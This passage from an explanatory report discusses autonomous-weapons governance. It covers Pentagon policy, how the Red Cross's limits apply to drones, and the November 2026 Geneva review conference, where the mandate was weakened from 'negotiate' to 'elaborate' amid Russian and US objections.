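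The Pentagon can also change or waive its own policy, so the 2023 text is not a reliable guide to what it allows at the end of 2026. Völkerrechtsblog quotes Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, as wanting to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and a senior review is one such barrier.

The Swedish drone trial of January 2026, held on a mapped test range with a pilot standing by, would probably have met most of the Red Cross's limits. If the same drone flew over a town with its link jammed, it would fail at least two of them, because civilians would be present and nobody could intervene.

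Neither set of rules was written for a case like Minab. Maven recommended targets and people approved them, and a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select its own target. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover such a strike, which would then be governed by Article 57.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". The members will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted.

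Most participating governments argued that the laws of war did not anticipate automated targeting. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a few objections were enough to prevent agreement.

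*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback. The Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

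The change of verb matters less than the consensus rule, because Russia and the United States could still have blocked the final text under a mandate to "negotiate". The new mandate gives the experts a task and a deadline, but it commits no state to any limit on duration, area or target before 2028, and perhaps not even then.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have many members, but the United States and Russia have joined neither.
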